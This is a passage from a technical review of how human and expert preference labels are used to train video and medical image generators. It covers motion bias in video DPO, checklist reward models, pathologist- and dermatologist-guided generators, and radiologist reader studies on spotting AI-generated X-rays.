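One remedy is to show labellers two clips with the same motion. Wu and colleagues took a real video, added some noise to two copies and had the generator remove it. The resulting clips kept the original movement but differed in detail, so labellers could no longer choose between them by how much they moved. Training on 10,000 such pairs, with a label for each one-second segment, kept the movement score at 0.680 and raised the visual quality score to 0.376. The labelling took about as long as judging 30,000 pairs of whole clips, but in more than 80% of the pairs, labellers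 preferred one clip in at least one segment.

Yang and colleagues instead change the weight of each clip in the DPO loss. If the winner's combined movement score is one point below the loser's, the winner's weight drops from 1 to 0.77 and the loser's rises to 1.23. The increase in the loser's weight would by itself push the generator further away from the clip with more movement. The trained generator's movement score was 43.3, slightly higher than before training, and its total score was 84.0. These results are hard to attribute to the weights alone, because the method also used a different reward model to choose the pairs.

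### A checklist in place of one verdict

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the judgement of a video into 64 yes-or-no questions in nine groups, such as stability, amount of movement and physics. Many of the questions are steps on a scale. For example, labellers say separately whether the detail is very refined, refined, not rough and not significantly rough. Trained labellers from a specialist company judged 33,000 clips, about 3,000 of them real, and gave two million answers.

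A model trained on these answers fills in the checklist for a new clip, and the clip's score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". The researchers fitted the weights to people's overall choices on 1,795 pairs of clips. A developer can therefore see how much each question contributed to a score, which they couldn't do with a single learned number.

The labellers' answers agreed 89.3% of the time. This is much higher than the agreement on whole images, but many of the questions are easy because few clips are extremely good or extremely bad. If 90% of the answers to a question were "no", two labellers would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 89.3% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.41.

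Questions about movement proved useful on longer clips. On two-second clips, the best image reward model predicted people's choices slightly better than VisionReward (75.4% against 74.4%). On six-second clips from a different benchmark, VisionReward reached 72.1%, compared with 62.5% for the best other model.

The checklist did not remove the bias towards still video, however. When Xu and colleagues used its total score to choose DPO pairs, the generator's movement score fell from 0.053 to 0.034. When they kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser in every group of questions, movement fell only to 0.042, and the total score rose more than before. A detailed label helps only if the training method keeps the details separate, because a gain in sharpness can offset a loss of movement once they are added together.

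### Single ratings and pairwise choices

A labeller can also rate each clip on its own. *AIGV-Assessor* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used both ratings and pairwise comparisons to build the AIGVQA-DB dataset, with 120 graduate students as labellers. Twenty people rated each of 576 clips from 1 to 5, and three people judged each of 30,000 pairs. Both groups gave separate answers for the quality of still frames, smoothness, amount of movement and match with the request. Separating smoothness from movement is useful because a clip with no movement can be perfectly smooth. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, did well on still frames and smoothness but lagged on movement.

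Ratings need a correction for generous and harsh labellers. Wang and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, divided by the spread of that person's ratings, and rescaled the result so that each person's average became 50. A 4 from someone who averages 3 therefore becomes a higher score than a 4 from someone who averages 4. Pairwise choices need no such correction, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of clips. In the paired part of AIGVQA-DB, the 36 clips for each request form 630 pairs, or 630,000 over 1,000 requests, so the researchers sampled fewer than 5% of them.

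Wang and colleagues argue that ratings miss small differences, since two clips can both deserve a 4 even if one is slightly better. Liu and colleagues could test this because their labellers both rated the clips and chose between them in pairs. Excluding ties, a reward model trained on the choices identified the clip with better motion quality 73.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for one trained on the ratings. For text alignment, the difference was less than one percentage point. Pairwise choices seem most valuable where differences are hard to rate on a scale.

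Ratings have an advantage over pairwise choices when the question is whether a clip is acceptable at all. If both clips show a rock rolling uphill, a pairwise choice still produces a winner. Bansal and colleagues therefore used ratings for physical plausibility.

### Judging physical plausibility

VideoPhy-2 tests generators on 197 actions, such as throwing a discus or bending an object until it breaks. Three people from a pool of twelve, all of whom had passed a qualification test, judged each clip. They rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the request and, in a separate task, how well it followed everyday physics. They also marked specific rules, such as "the ball should go down", as followed, violated or impossible to determine. Labellers did not see the request during the physics task, so a clip that showed the wrong action could still get full marks for physics. At the stated wage of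 $18 an hour, the spending on test labels would cover about 50 seconds per labeller per clip.

The labellers agreed 75% to 80% of the time, apparently without a correction for chance. In *VideoPhy* (2024), the predecessor of this benchmark, they agreed 75% of the time on whether a clip matched the request and 70% on whether it followed physics. In early 2025 the best generator, Wan2.1-14B, scored at least 4 on both questions for 32.6% of requests. Newer generators have since replaced those tested. Physical plausibility had a correlation of 0.09 with an automatic measure of beauty and 0.002 with the amount of motion. Training a generator to make prettier clips is therefore unlikely to make them more physically plausible.

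Later benchmarks report agreement corrected for chance. In *MotionInsight* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for whether objects stay consistent, 0.74 for physical plausibility and 0.68 for continuity of motion. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026), three labellers per item answered yes-or-no questions about clips with sound, and kappa was 0.67 over 19,232 items. A pilot for *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) found less agreement on physics than on objects or actions, and noisier ratings when a clip broke physical laws. Labellers may all see that something is wrong but differ on how much it matters.

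Studies that use people to label generated video mostly assume that viewers can see whether the physics is right. *PhyMetric* (2026) used 50 labellers, who did not need to be physics experts, and favoured scenes in which an ordinary viewer could recognise the physical effect. *PhyGround* (2026) showed 459 labellers worked examples before they rated anything, and kept the work of 352 after quality checks. For *PhyRubric* (2026), an AI agent labelled each clip and people then verified the labels. Agreement among non-experts is good evidence about how familiar things such as balls, water and falling pots move, but much weaker evidence about movements few people have seen, such as those in surgery.

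## Training medical image generators on clinicians' judgements

Researchers generate medical images mainly to train diagnostic software. Real scans can be scarce because privacy rules limit sharing and some diseases are rare. Generated images can fill these gaps only if they are clinically plausible, meaning consistent with anatomy, disease and clinical practice, because a classifier trained on malformed cells may misread real ones. An image can look entirely real to most people and still be clinically implausible, so the labels have to come from clinicians.

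### One pathologist and 3,936 bone-marrow cells

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, appear to have been the first to train a medical image generator on a clinician's labels. They worked with bone marrow cells, which pathologists classify to diagnose blood cancers. They trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images of single cells, 128 for each of 16 cell types, to generate a new 64×64-pixel image of a cell from the name of its type.

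An expert pathologist checked generated cells against seven criteria:

- cell size (lymphocytes are generally smaller than monocytes)
- the shape and size of the nucleus (a horseshoe in some neutrophils, several lobes in others)
- how much of the cell the nucleus fills (usually more in immature cells)
- the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus
- the pattern of the chromatin, the DNA and proteins inside the nucleus (dense and clumped in lymphocytes)
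- inclusions, which are distinct bodies inside the cell
- granules (large and orange-pink in eosinophils, large and dark purple in basophils)

The pathologist labelled each image as either plausible or implausible, and an image that failed any criterion counted as implausible. Sun and colleagues chose this format to save time, and it let them collect 3,936 labels. The labels don't record which criterion failed, but Sun and colleagues give some of the pathologist's reasons, such as a nucleus that should have had two lobes and a red blood cell that was not red enough.

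Like the ratings of physical plausibility in video, these labels apply to single images rather than pairs, which suits a generator whose images are usually implausible. The pathologist rejected 185 of the 214 generated basophils (86%), so about three in four random pairs would have contained two implausible cells.

### From yes-or-no labels to a better generator

The reward model takes an image and the cell type it is supposed to show, and predicts the pathologist's label, which is 1 for an implausible image and 0 for a plausible one. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

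Sun and colleagues added real images to this training. They assigned each real cell one of the 16 types at random and labelled it implausible if the type was wrong, as it was for 15 in 16 cells on average. These examples train the reward model to reject well-formed cells of the wrong type, while the pathologist's labels train it to reject malformed cells. The extra labels took no further work because experts had already agreed on the type of every real cell.

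The last step trains the generator on generated and real images together. Let g be the reward model's prediction for a generated image, from 0 (plausible) to 1 (implausible). The loss is

loss = average of [−(1 − g) × log P(generated image | cell type)] + β × average of [−log P(real image | cell type)]

where P is the probability that the generator gives to an image, and β sets the influence of the real images. The published formula uses the reward model's output as the weight. If that output is g, the generator would learn to produce more of the cells that the pathologist rejected. The weight must therefore be 1 − g, and the paper's overview diagram does describe the weights as plausibility scores.

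If g is 0.1 for one generated cell and 0.9 for another, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the first has nine times as much influence on training. This loss makes bad images rarer only by making good ones more probable, whereas DPO also pushes the generator away from bad images directly. The second part of the loss keeps the generator's output close to real cells, much as a drift penalty keeps other generators close to their original version.

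### Checking the rise from 21% to 75%

To test the newly trained model, Sun and colleagues generated 400 images with it and 400 with the original model, with 25 images of each cell type per model. A pathologist judged 21% of the original model's images and 75% of the new model's images plausible. The percentage rose for every cell type, although the new model's results ranged from 40% for monocytes to 100% for basophils.

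The 21% figure is puzzling, because the pathologist in the labelling round had accepted 1,484 of the 3,936 images from the original model, or 38%. At that rate, about 150 of the 400 later images should have been plausible, give or take about 10 by chance, but the pathologist accepted only 84. The mix of cell types can't explain the gap, since weighting every type equally only lowers the earlier figure to 37%.

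The drop was also uneven across cell types. Acceptance of myelocytes, an intermediate stage in white blood cell development, fell from 51% to 8%, while acceptance of mast cells rose from 34% to 40%. This pattern would fit standards changing for particular cell types. Myelocytes lie between two similar stages, so a small change in how a pathologist distinguishes the stages could turn many acceptances into rejections.

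A single pathologist's standard may have drifted over thousands of images. The original model's cells may also have looked worse beside the improved ones. Sun and colleagues do not state that the same pathologist did both rounds, so a different one may have done the second. Or the researchers may have generated the second set with different settings that made the images worse. A second pathologist's labels on some of the same images would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

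The comparison can still be fair under a stricter standard if the pathologist applied it equally to both sets of 400 images. But Sun and colleagues do not say whether the pathologist was blinded to which model made each image. A rater who knows which images should be better may judge them more leniently. In *CRAFT* (2026), which also trains a generator on a clinical reward, two doctors each ranked generated chest X-rays for 100 cases, with the images in random order and no method names. This removes that source of bias, but the doctors still had to combine clinical plausibility and overall image quality in a single ranking.

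The evaluation by Sun and colleagues also included no real cells, so it is unknown how many of those the pathologist would have accepted at such a low resolution. This makes it hard to tell how far 75% is from the best possible result.

### A test on real cells

In a second test, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the generated images, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on generated cells and tested them on 512 held-back real cells. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of cells assigned to a type that belong to it) and recall (the share of cells of that type that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 100.

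| Images used to train the classifier | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|
| Generated, without feedback | 60.3 |
| Generated, with automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.5 |
| Generated, with the pathologist's labels | 71.8 |
| Generated, with the pathologist's labels and real cells with swapped types | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed about four fifths of the F1 gap between training on generated images and training on real ones. The pathologist's labels account for 11.5 of the 15.5 points gained, and the swapped types for the other 4. Automatic feedback added only 3.1 points, and even that may be noise, because an earlier comparison in the same paper reported an F1 of 56.8 for the original generator on what appears to be the same test.

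This is better evidence than the pathologist's second round, but it is not entirely independent of the training. The reward model used a ResNeXt-50 network trained to classify cell types, and the test classifier was also a ResNeXt-50. Training may therefore have favoured cells that this kind of network classifies easily. Testing with a different kind of classifier would help show whether it did.

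After training on the labels, the share of real cells with a similar generated cell rose from 57% to 85%, so the images did not lose variety, which often happens with training on preferences. Sun and colleagues also report a clear improvement from training on only 10% of the labels, or about 394 images, and further gains from the rest.

They then taught the generator a distinction missing from its original data. Neutrophils come in a band form and a segmented form, and a high share of band neutrophils can indicate acute infection. The pathologist marked examples of each form, and the generator partly learned to draw either on request, with a classification accuracy of 72% on the two forms.

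### A dermatologist's checklist applied by GPT-4o

The pathologist's time was the main limit on the number of labels. *PrefPaint* (2025) has the same limit because it uses doctors' feedback to train a model that paints polyps into medical images. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the work with a method called MAGIC, in which a dermatologist writes down what to look for and an AI model checks the images for it.

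Wang and colleagues chose 20 skin conditions, and the dermatologist wrote a checklist for each with five entries: location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. Their example checklist for lupus describes a rash on the face, in a symmetric butterfly shape across the cheeks, that is pink to red on light skin and scaly or scarred.

The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, starts from a real photograph of one condition, adds some noise, then removes it while steering the image towards another condition. This changes the disease but leaves most of the body part unchanged. The generator makes two versions of each image, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can interpret images, answers yes or no to each of the five entries for each version. The version with more "yes" answers wins, unless neither gets more than two, in which case both lose. If they tie at three or more,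 both win.

Of 1,024 pairs, 397 had a single winner, 295 had two winners and 332 had two losers. Ordinary DPO could learn a preference only from the 397.

Medical experts then used the same checklists to score 200 images from each version of the generator. The share of images that met at least three of the five criteria was 18.5% before training on feedback, 55.5% after training with DPO, and 38.9% after training with a reward model and weighted images, much as Sun and colleagues had done.

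This is a large improvement, but 44.5% of the images still met two criteria or fewer. Three out of five is also a lenient standard, because an image can meet it with the right location, colour and texture even if the lesion is the wrong type and shape. Location is the easiest criterion to meet, because the original photograph largely determines it.

Wang and colleagues also added the generated images to 3,100 real photographs and trained classifiers to recognise the 20 conditions. The accuracy of a small network, ResNet18, rose by 9.0 points, from 29.3% to 38.3%. When they replaced the detailed checklists with one-sentence descriptions, the gain was only 3.5 points. The detail the dermatologist wrote down evidently mattered, although five separate answers may also have helped GPT-4o distinguish similar images.

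The same comparison with DINOv2, a stronger network, gives four results for the short descriptions that are identical to those for the reward-model version of MAGIC. This looks like a copying error, so only the ResNet18 comparison can be relied on. With the detailed checklists, DINOv2 improved from 49.9% to 55.0%. Switching from ResNet18 to DINOv2 therefore helped more than adding generated images did.

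Generated images are more useful when real ones are scarce. With only 310 real photographs, MAGIC raised DINOv2's accuracy from 26.5% to 37.4%, and to 40.3% when it also used another 310 photographs without diagnoses as starting points. DINOv2 still did better, at 49.9%, with all 3,100 real photographs and no generated ones.

### What remains of the expert's judgement

In MAGIC, the dermatologist decides what a disease should look like, and GPT-4o decides whether an image matches. The pathologist in the bone-marrow study did both. Sun and colleagues wanted a person to inspect the images because generators fail in too many unpredictable ways to list in advance. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that developers should break a medical task into simple visual questions that a general-purpose model can answer.

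A checklist works well for features that must be present, but it can miss things that should be absent. A face with a perfect butterfly rash and a malformed ear could meet all five criteria for lupus, though a dermatologist would notice the ear without being told to check it. The criteria also count equally, although a butterfly rash is much stronger evidence of lupus than redness is.

Some entries can't be fully checked from a photograph. The list for actinic keratosis, a skin condition caused by sun exposure, describes a surface like sandpaper that may feel hard or wart-like. GPT-4o has to infer this texture from the picture because it can't touch the skin as a doctor can.

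The evidence that GPT-4o applied the lists sensibly is indirect. Training on its answers produced images that experts scored more highly, which would be unlikely if the answers had been mostly wrong. But the experts used the same lists, so their scores measure only how many of the listed criteria the images met. The gain in classifier accuracy is more convincing because it was measured on real photographs.

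Wang and colleagues also chose conditions with many images and well-established descriptions from sources such as the Mayo Clinic. Developers most need generated images of rare conditions, for which a dermatologist may find it harder to write a reliable list.

*Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) replaces expert labels with scores from a model that performs a task on surgical images. The model scores each generated image, and these scores determine which images the generator should prefer. This method aims directly at producing useful training data, but a surgeon might still find the preferred images implausible.

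### Plausible for which patient?

The same disease can look different in different patients. Psoriasis, for example, is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. A generator trained mostly on images of light skin may therefore draw the wrong colour for a patient with dark skin. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with preference labels that name the patient group as well as the disease. The study used skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. Only 10.6% of the skin photographs showed dark skin.

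Physicians saw two images with a description such as "Age above 75, Demented" and chose the one that matched it better, even if the other looked more realistic. For this description, they looked for a shrunken cortex and wide grooves on the brain's surface, while for healthy people of the same age they looked for narrower grooves.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and used its scores in a DPO-style loss for the generator. They also showed the generator more examples from rare groups, added a loss to keep groups distinct, and gave more weight to poorly served groups when they trained classifiers. The classifiers performed more evenly across groups, but it is hard to say how much of this came from the physicians' labels.

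In a separate blinded review, experts compared generated images with originals, using 20 pairs for each image type. They chose the generated image in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the X-ray pairs and 25% of the MRI pairs. With one answer per pair, these are 17, 11 and 5 out of 20, so the true rates could be quite different. The X-ray result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Li and colleagues did not measure agreement between experts.

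The experts may have preferred the generated skin images because these showed the disease in a more typical form. Greater realism can't be the reason, since the original images came from real patients. Typical images would be useful in a textbook, but a classifier also needs to learn from the atypical cases that doctors see in practice.

The experts probably saw something in the original MRI scans that the generated ones lacked. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen the generated image about half the time. They would have chosen it five or fewer times out of 20 only about 2% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the result was low because dementia is hard to judge from a single slice of the brain, but that difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it. The experts were choosing the image that better matched a disease, which is a different task from detecting synthetic X-rays.

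### Translating one patient's scan into another type

Some generators translate a patient's scan into another type of scan, such as CT into PET. The result has to be right for that patient as well as plausible. A CT scan mainly shows anatomy, while a PET scan shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, which can reveal tumours. A generated PET scan of a healthy body would be plausible but wrong for a patient with cancer.

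Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalDPO*, trained generators to turn CT into PET without human labels. Their data includes real CT and PET scans of the same patients, so the real PET scan served as the reference. For each CT slice, a generator made 20 candidate PET images. A program then compared each candidate with the real image on the location of high-uptake areas, structure, and two measures of brightness error.

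These measures often disagreed. The same candidate scored best on both location and structure for only 15.9% of slices, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the winner beat the loser on all four measures. For one of their two generators, this left 48,545 pairs from 12,704 CT slices.

Training on these pairs with DPO alone made both generators, BBDM and CPDM, much worse. The table shows their average error in brightness on test scans, where lower is better.

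| Training after the original model | BBDM | CPDM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 711 | 751 |
| DPO alone | 2,143 | 1,498 |
| More of the original training | 701 | 755 |
| DPO and the original training together | 626 | 712 |

Continuing the original training alongside DPO stops the generator from getting worse at producing preferred and rejected images alike, because that training keeps moving the output closer to the patient's real scan.

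The pairs only rank one image above another. On a scale where 1 means a perfect overlap with the real areas of high uptake, the winners averaged 0.51 and the losers 0.22. A winner could therefore miss a large part of what a doctor would want to see. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity between images and did not test whether doctors could find tumours in them.

Often there is no real target scan to compare with. *Human-Guided Shade Artifact Suppression in CBCT-to-MDCT Translation via Schrödinger Bridge* (Kang and Park, 2025) describes translating head scans from cone-beam CT, which is common in dentistry, into the style of standard CT. An earlier generator had left false shading in some translations. Experts marked 4,075 translated slices as good and 712 as bad, based on shading and clinical quality.

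Kang and Park gave these labels to a new generator as an input, so that a user could ask it for a "good" image. They then generated up to 54 candidate images per slice by varying the generator's settings, and two expert raters chose between them in knockout tournaments. The winners became new training examples. On the 99 test slices with shading, the new generator removed it completely in 96.2% of cases, compared with 96.0% for an earlier method that also used human feedback, a difference of less than one slice.

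The experts' labels described shading and quality, so the generator had to get the anatomy from the patient's own scan. When Kang and Park removed that scan from the generator's input, the images still looked realistic at first glance, but parts of the anatomy were distorted. In another test, they gave the generator clean scans and asked for "bad" images, and it added shading, mostly in soft tissue at the back of the head.

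## Whether clinicians can tell a realistic image from a correct one

Clinicians who label generated medical images don't all answer the same question. The pathologist in the bone-marrow study checked cells against a list of criteria, while the experts in *FairGen* judged which image better matched a disease. Such judgements usually combine some of the four questions below. Suppose a user has asked a generator for a chest X-ray with fluid around the left lung.

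| Question | For this X-ray | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image technically good? | Is it sharp, well exposed and free of stray marks? | Whether the anatomy and the disease are right |
| Is it real? | Did it come from an X-ray machine? | Whether it is sharp, and whether it shows any fluid |
| Does it show the stated finding? | Is there fluid around the left lung? | Whether the rest of the chest makes sense |
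| Is what it shows medically possible? | Could a person's chest look like this? | Whether it shows the fluid that the user asked for |

Unless the scan was faulty, an image from a real patient shows something medically possible, but a medically possible image need not come from a patient. A radiologist can recognise a generated X-ray by its grain without finding anything medically wrong with it, or mistake it for a real one without confirming that its anatomy is correct.

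### Diagnosing images without knowing which are real

The clearest evidence that realism and correctness can differ is an early reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a set of images under controlled conditions. Wu, Kurugol and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, generated X-rays of a small fracture at the lower end of the shin bone that strongly suggests child abuse. Their hospital had only 73 suitable images of this fracture from more than 12 years.

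Three radiologists looked at 200 images, half real and half generated. Half of each kind showed the fracture. In the first session, the radiologists did not know that any images were generated, and they said only whether each one showed the fracture. They were right 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. More than a month later, they looked at the same images again and tried to say which were real. They were right 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05. One of them gave the same answer for 186 of the 200 images.

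The radiologists found the fracture more reliably in the generated images than in the real ones. All three spotted all 50 generated fractures, but each missed two to four of the 50 real ones. The generator may have drawn the fracture more distinctly than it usually appears in patients.

In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) found that five radiologists classified 73.7% of generated chest X-rays correctly, compared with 58.6% of real ones. The radiologists did much better on generated images than on real ones for enlarged hearts (84% against 48%) and fluid around the lungs (81% against 61%), but no better for small lung masses. Myong and colleagues suggest that their generator exaggerated large, distinctive features. Wrong labels could also explain part of the gap, because software had assigned many of the diagnoses in the public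 collections of real X-rays.

If generators do exaggerate findings, a label that records only whether the finding is visible will favour textbook cases. The experts in *FairGen* may have favoured such cases in skin images.

### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues asked a larger group similar questions in a study that *Radiology* published in March 2026. The 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

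The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, describes three phases. In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave a diagnosis for each, without knowing that GPT-4o had generated half of the X-rays. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. This percentage doesn't measure how many of the fakes they recognised.

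In the second phase, the radiologists knew that some images were generated and tried to pick them out. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% and averaged 75%. The third phase used 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a generator built for this type of image. Average accuracy was 70%, and the difference from the second phase may be due to chance.

JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the radiologists identified clinical findings with about 92% accuracy on both real and generated X-rays. Most of them therefore read the generated images successfully without remarking that anything was odd. A radiologist looking for a fracture has little reason to think about the grain of the image, so developers can't rely on clinicians to report problems they weren't asked about.

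Years of experience did not predict how well the radiologists detected generated images, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others, probably because many of the telltale signs were in the bones. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, lists the most common signs as overly smooth bones of even thickness (47% of cases), uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%).

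Most of these signs concern texture, and an image could have all three and still show a fracture in a possible place. Others are closer to medical errors, such as the fractures Tordjman describes, which looked unusually clean and often broke only one side of the bone. A specialist might reasonably object to such a fracture even if the image's texture were perfect. A bare "fake" label does not record which kind of fault the radiologist saw, so a generator trained on it might learn to add convincing grain without correcting the fractures.

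### Single images and side-by-side pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested newer general-purpose generators from OpenAI and Google. They took the findings from the radiology reports of 320 patients, each with one of four chest conditions. Each generator made two images of each case, one from the text alone and one by adding the disease to a normal X-ray of someone else of the same sex and similar age (image-conditioned generation).

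Four radiologists judged the 320 real and 1,280 generated images one at a time. They saw the patient's age, sex and main finding, and said whether the image was real. They correctly identified 45.0% of the generated images and 92.4% of the real ones. Image-conditioned images were harder to identify as generated than those made from text alone (34.0% against 56.1%), presumably because most of the picture came from a real X-ray.

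Agreement between radiologists (kappa) was 0.31 for the text-only images and 0.13 for the image-conditioned ones. The fakes they caught therefore varied greatly from one radiologist to another, so a single reader's verdict on one of these images would be a poor label.

The researchers then showed each radiologist the image-conditioned fakes that he or she had missed, each beside the real X-ray that had supplied its finding, and asked which of the two was generated. The radiologists chose correctly for 79.1% of the OpenAI images and 84.4% of the Google images, or 82% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

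Part of this gain comes from the form of the question. A radiologist with a slight doubt about a single image could still call it real, and the results suggest that they usually did. In a forced choice, a slight doubt is enough to pick the right image. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating what people perceive from how cautious they are, gives a rough estimate of this effect. It predicts from the combined single-image results that the radiologists would get about 66% of the missed images right even if they saw nothing new in them. They actually got 82% right, which suggests that a second look beside a real X-ray also revealed faults. However, the calculation treats the four radiologists as one, and their accuracy in the paired test ranged from 61% to 98% on the OpenAI images.

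These results support showing labellers a real image beside a generated one when they judge whether the generated one looks right. In an ordinary preference pair, both images are generated, so if the bones are too smooth in both, neither stands out and the labeller will choose for some other reason. A better format might show each generated image beside a real one with the same finding and ask labellers to rate each generated image separately. This is hardest to arrange for rare diseases.

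Wang and colleagues tested only whether radiologists could recognise generated images. They state that they did not check whether the images showed the right disease or its right extent, and the radiologists did not record what made them identify an image as generated. Generated images also made up 80% of the set, far more than a hospital would encounter. The 45.0% therefore doesn't mean that the other 55% of the images were clinically plausible.

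### Realistic scans with the wrong contents

Errors that leave an image looking natural are the most worrying for a labeller. *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) reports a test in which four readers judged generated scans, first blind and then beside the patient's real scan. In one case, the readers rated the generated scan equal in quality to the real one, but all four judged the clinical impact of its errors to be major. The generator had misplaced the tumour and got its extent wrong. A reader who saw only the generated scan would have had little chance of noticing these errors.

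All four readers also judged the impact to be major in three other cases, where the image quality was visibly worse. Poor quality is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that an image is correct.

Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, report a similar problem with ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. Clinicians rated the images 4.00 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility, but the images often didn't match the patient the user had described. Of 34 pairs meant to show people of different body mass index, only 18 showed the intended difference correctly.

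The generated Doppler images had a different fault, which was that their parts did not agree with one another. A Doppler scan combines a picture of the vessel, a display of the blood flow and a graph of its speed over time. Someone who checked each part separately could accept all three, although no patient could have produced the combination.

An image can also be persuasive because it fits what a doctor expects. Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026), in *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, generated prostate MRI scans from only a patient's age and PSA blood test result, which doctors use to assess prostate cancer risk. A radiologist compared 50 of these personalised scans with scans from a model given no patient information. The radiologist knew each patient's age and PSA result but not how either scan was made.

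The radiologist found the personalised scan more plausible in 38 of the 50 pairs (76%), but also rated it as more likely to mislead in 18 pairs (36%). Some of these scans had clearer anatomy but also contained small, distinct features that could lead a clinician to a specific interpretation. A generator can't locate a tumour from a patient's age and blood test, so any such feature in that patient's scan is invented. A preference label would record that the radiologist chose the personalised scan, but not that it was more likely to mislead.

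The radiologist may have preferred these scans because they suited the patient, or because the personalised model produced better images in general. Its images were closer to real scans overall on an automatic measure, and the radiologist rated their anatomy higher. Giving the same model another patient's age and PSA result would help separate the two explanations. With only one radiologist, there is also no way to tell how much the results reflect that person's habits.

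### Surgical video at four levels

In a video, a clinician also has to check actions and their consequences. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, built a test called SurgVeo from 50 clips of real operations. Eighteen show keyhole (laparoscopic) removal of the womb, and 32 show surgery on the pituitary gland through the nose. Veo-3, a Google video generator, received the first frame of each clip with a text prompt and generated the next eight seconds.

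Two surgeons from each specialty scored the clips in their field from 1 to 5 at four levels of plausibility:

- Appearance covers clarity, lighting, tissue texture and smooth motion.
- Instrument operation covers whether the instruments exist and whether someone is handling them properly.
- Environment feedback covers how tissue responds, for example by stretching or bleeding.
- Surgical intent covers whether the actions serve a sensible purpose at that stage of the operation.

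The surgeons gave separate scores for the clip at one, three and eight seconds. The table shows the averages at one and eight seconds for the baseline prompt, which names the operation but not its current stage.

| Level | Laparoscopic, 1 s | Laparoscopic, 8 s | Pituitary, 1 s | Pituitary, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.41 |
| Instrument operation | 3.36 | 1.78 | 2.77 | 1.75 |
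| Environment feedback | 3.06 | 1.64 | 2.84 | 1.78 |
| Surgical intent | 3.11 | 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.13 |

Appearance scores hardly declined, while the other scores fell steeply. The early scores were probably helped by the real first frame, because little can go wrong within a second of it. By eight seconds, the average for intent in pituitary surgery was so close to the minimum of 1 that at least 56 of the 64 ratings must have been 1, if both surgeons scored every clip. Naming the current stage in the prompt made little difference. Veo-3 dates from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how good today's generators are, but they show how much scores can differ across the four levels.

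A labeller without surgical training could judge how realistic a video looks but would have little basis for judging whether the surgery is correct. In one clip, the real surgeon applies biological glue to the dura, the membrane around the brain, but the generated version shows an instrument wiping the dura with a cotton pad. A layperson couldn't tell from the picture that glue should come next. In another clip, Veo-3 generated an instrument that doesn't exist, which a layperson might take for a real but unfamiliar tool.

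The surgeons' list of errors suggests that an untrained labeller would miss many of them. Visual distortions made up only 6.2% of the errors in the laparoscopic clips and 2.8% in the pituitary clips. A layperson might also notice some of the others, such as a block of gel foam that moves as one solid piece when a suction tool touches it. Chen and colleagues did not test laypeople, so the share they would notice is unknown. But untrained labellers choosing between two such clips would mostly choose the clearer picture.

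Unlike most labellers, the surgeons could compare each generated clip with what really happened next. This makes errors easier to find, but it can also lead them to judge similarity to the real clip instead of plausibility. In one published error, a dissecting instrument moves right where the real one moved left. That movement may well be wrong, but a surgeon who saw only the generated clip might have accepted it. Several next steps can be reasonable in an operation, so some of the low scores for intent may reflect a departure from the real clip and not a mistake. The invented instruments, however, are wrong whatever the real surgeon did. Asking other surgeons to score the clips without the reference would show how much the comparison affects the scores.

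High scores also need careful interpretation. One of the best-rated examples shows a pause in a pituitary operation, when almost nothing happens. Unless the labels also record whether the requested step took place, surgeons' ratings could therefore push a generator towards inactivity, much as ordinary viewers' preferences push it towards still video.

### Asking clinicians one thing at a time

Some researchers still use ratings of how realistic an image looks as evidence that it is clinically plausible. *SurgRFO* (2026) describes a generator of chest X-rays that contain objects left behind by surgeons. Two raters gave real and generated images similar scores for quality. One mistook 30% of the generated images for real, and the other 25%. The paper presents these results as evidence of clinical plausibility, but they don't measure whether a surgical object could end up where the image shows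 it.

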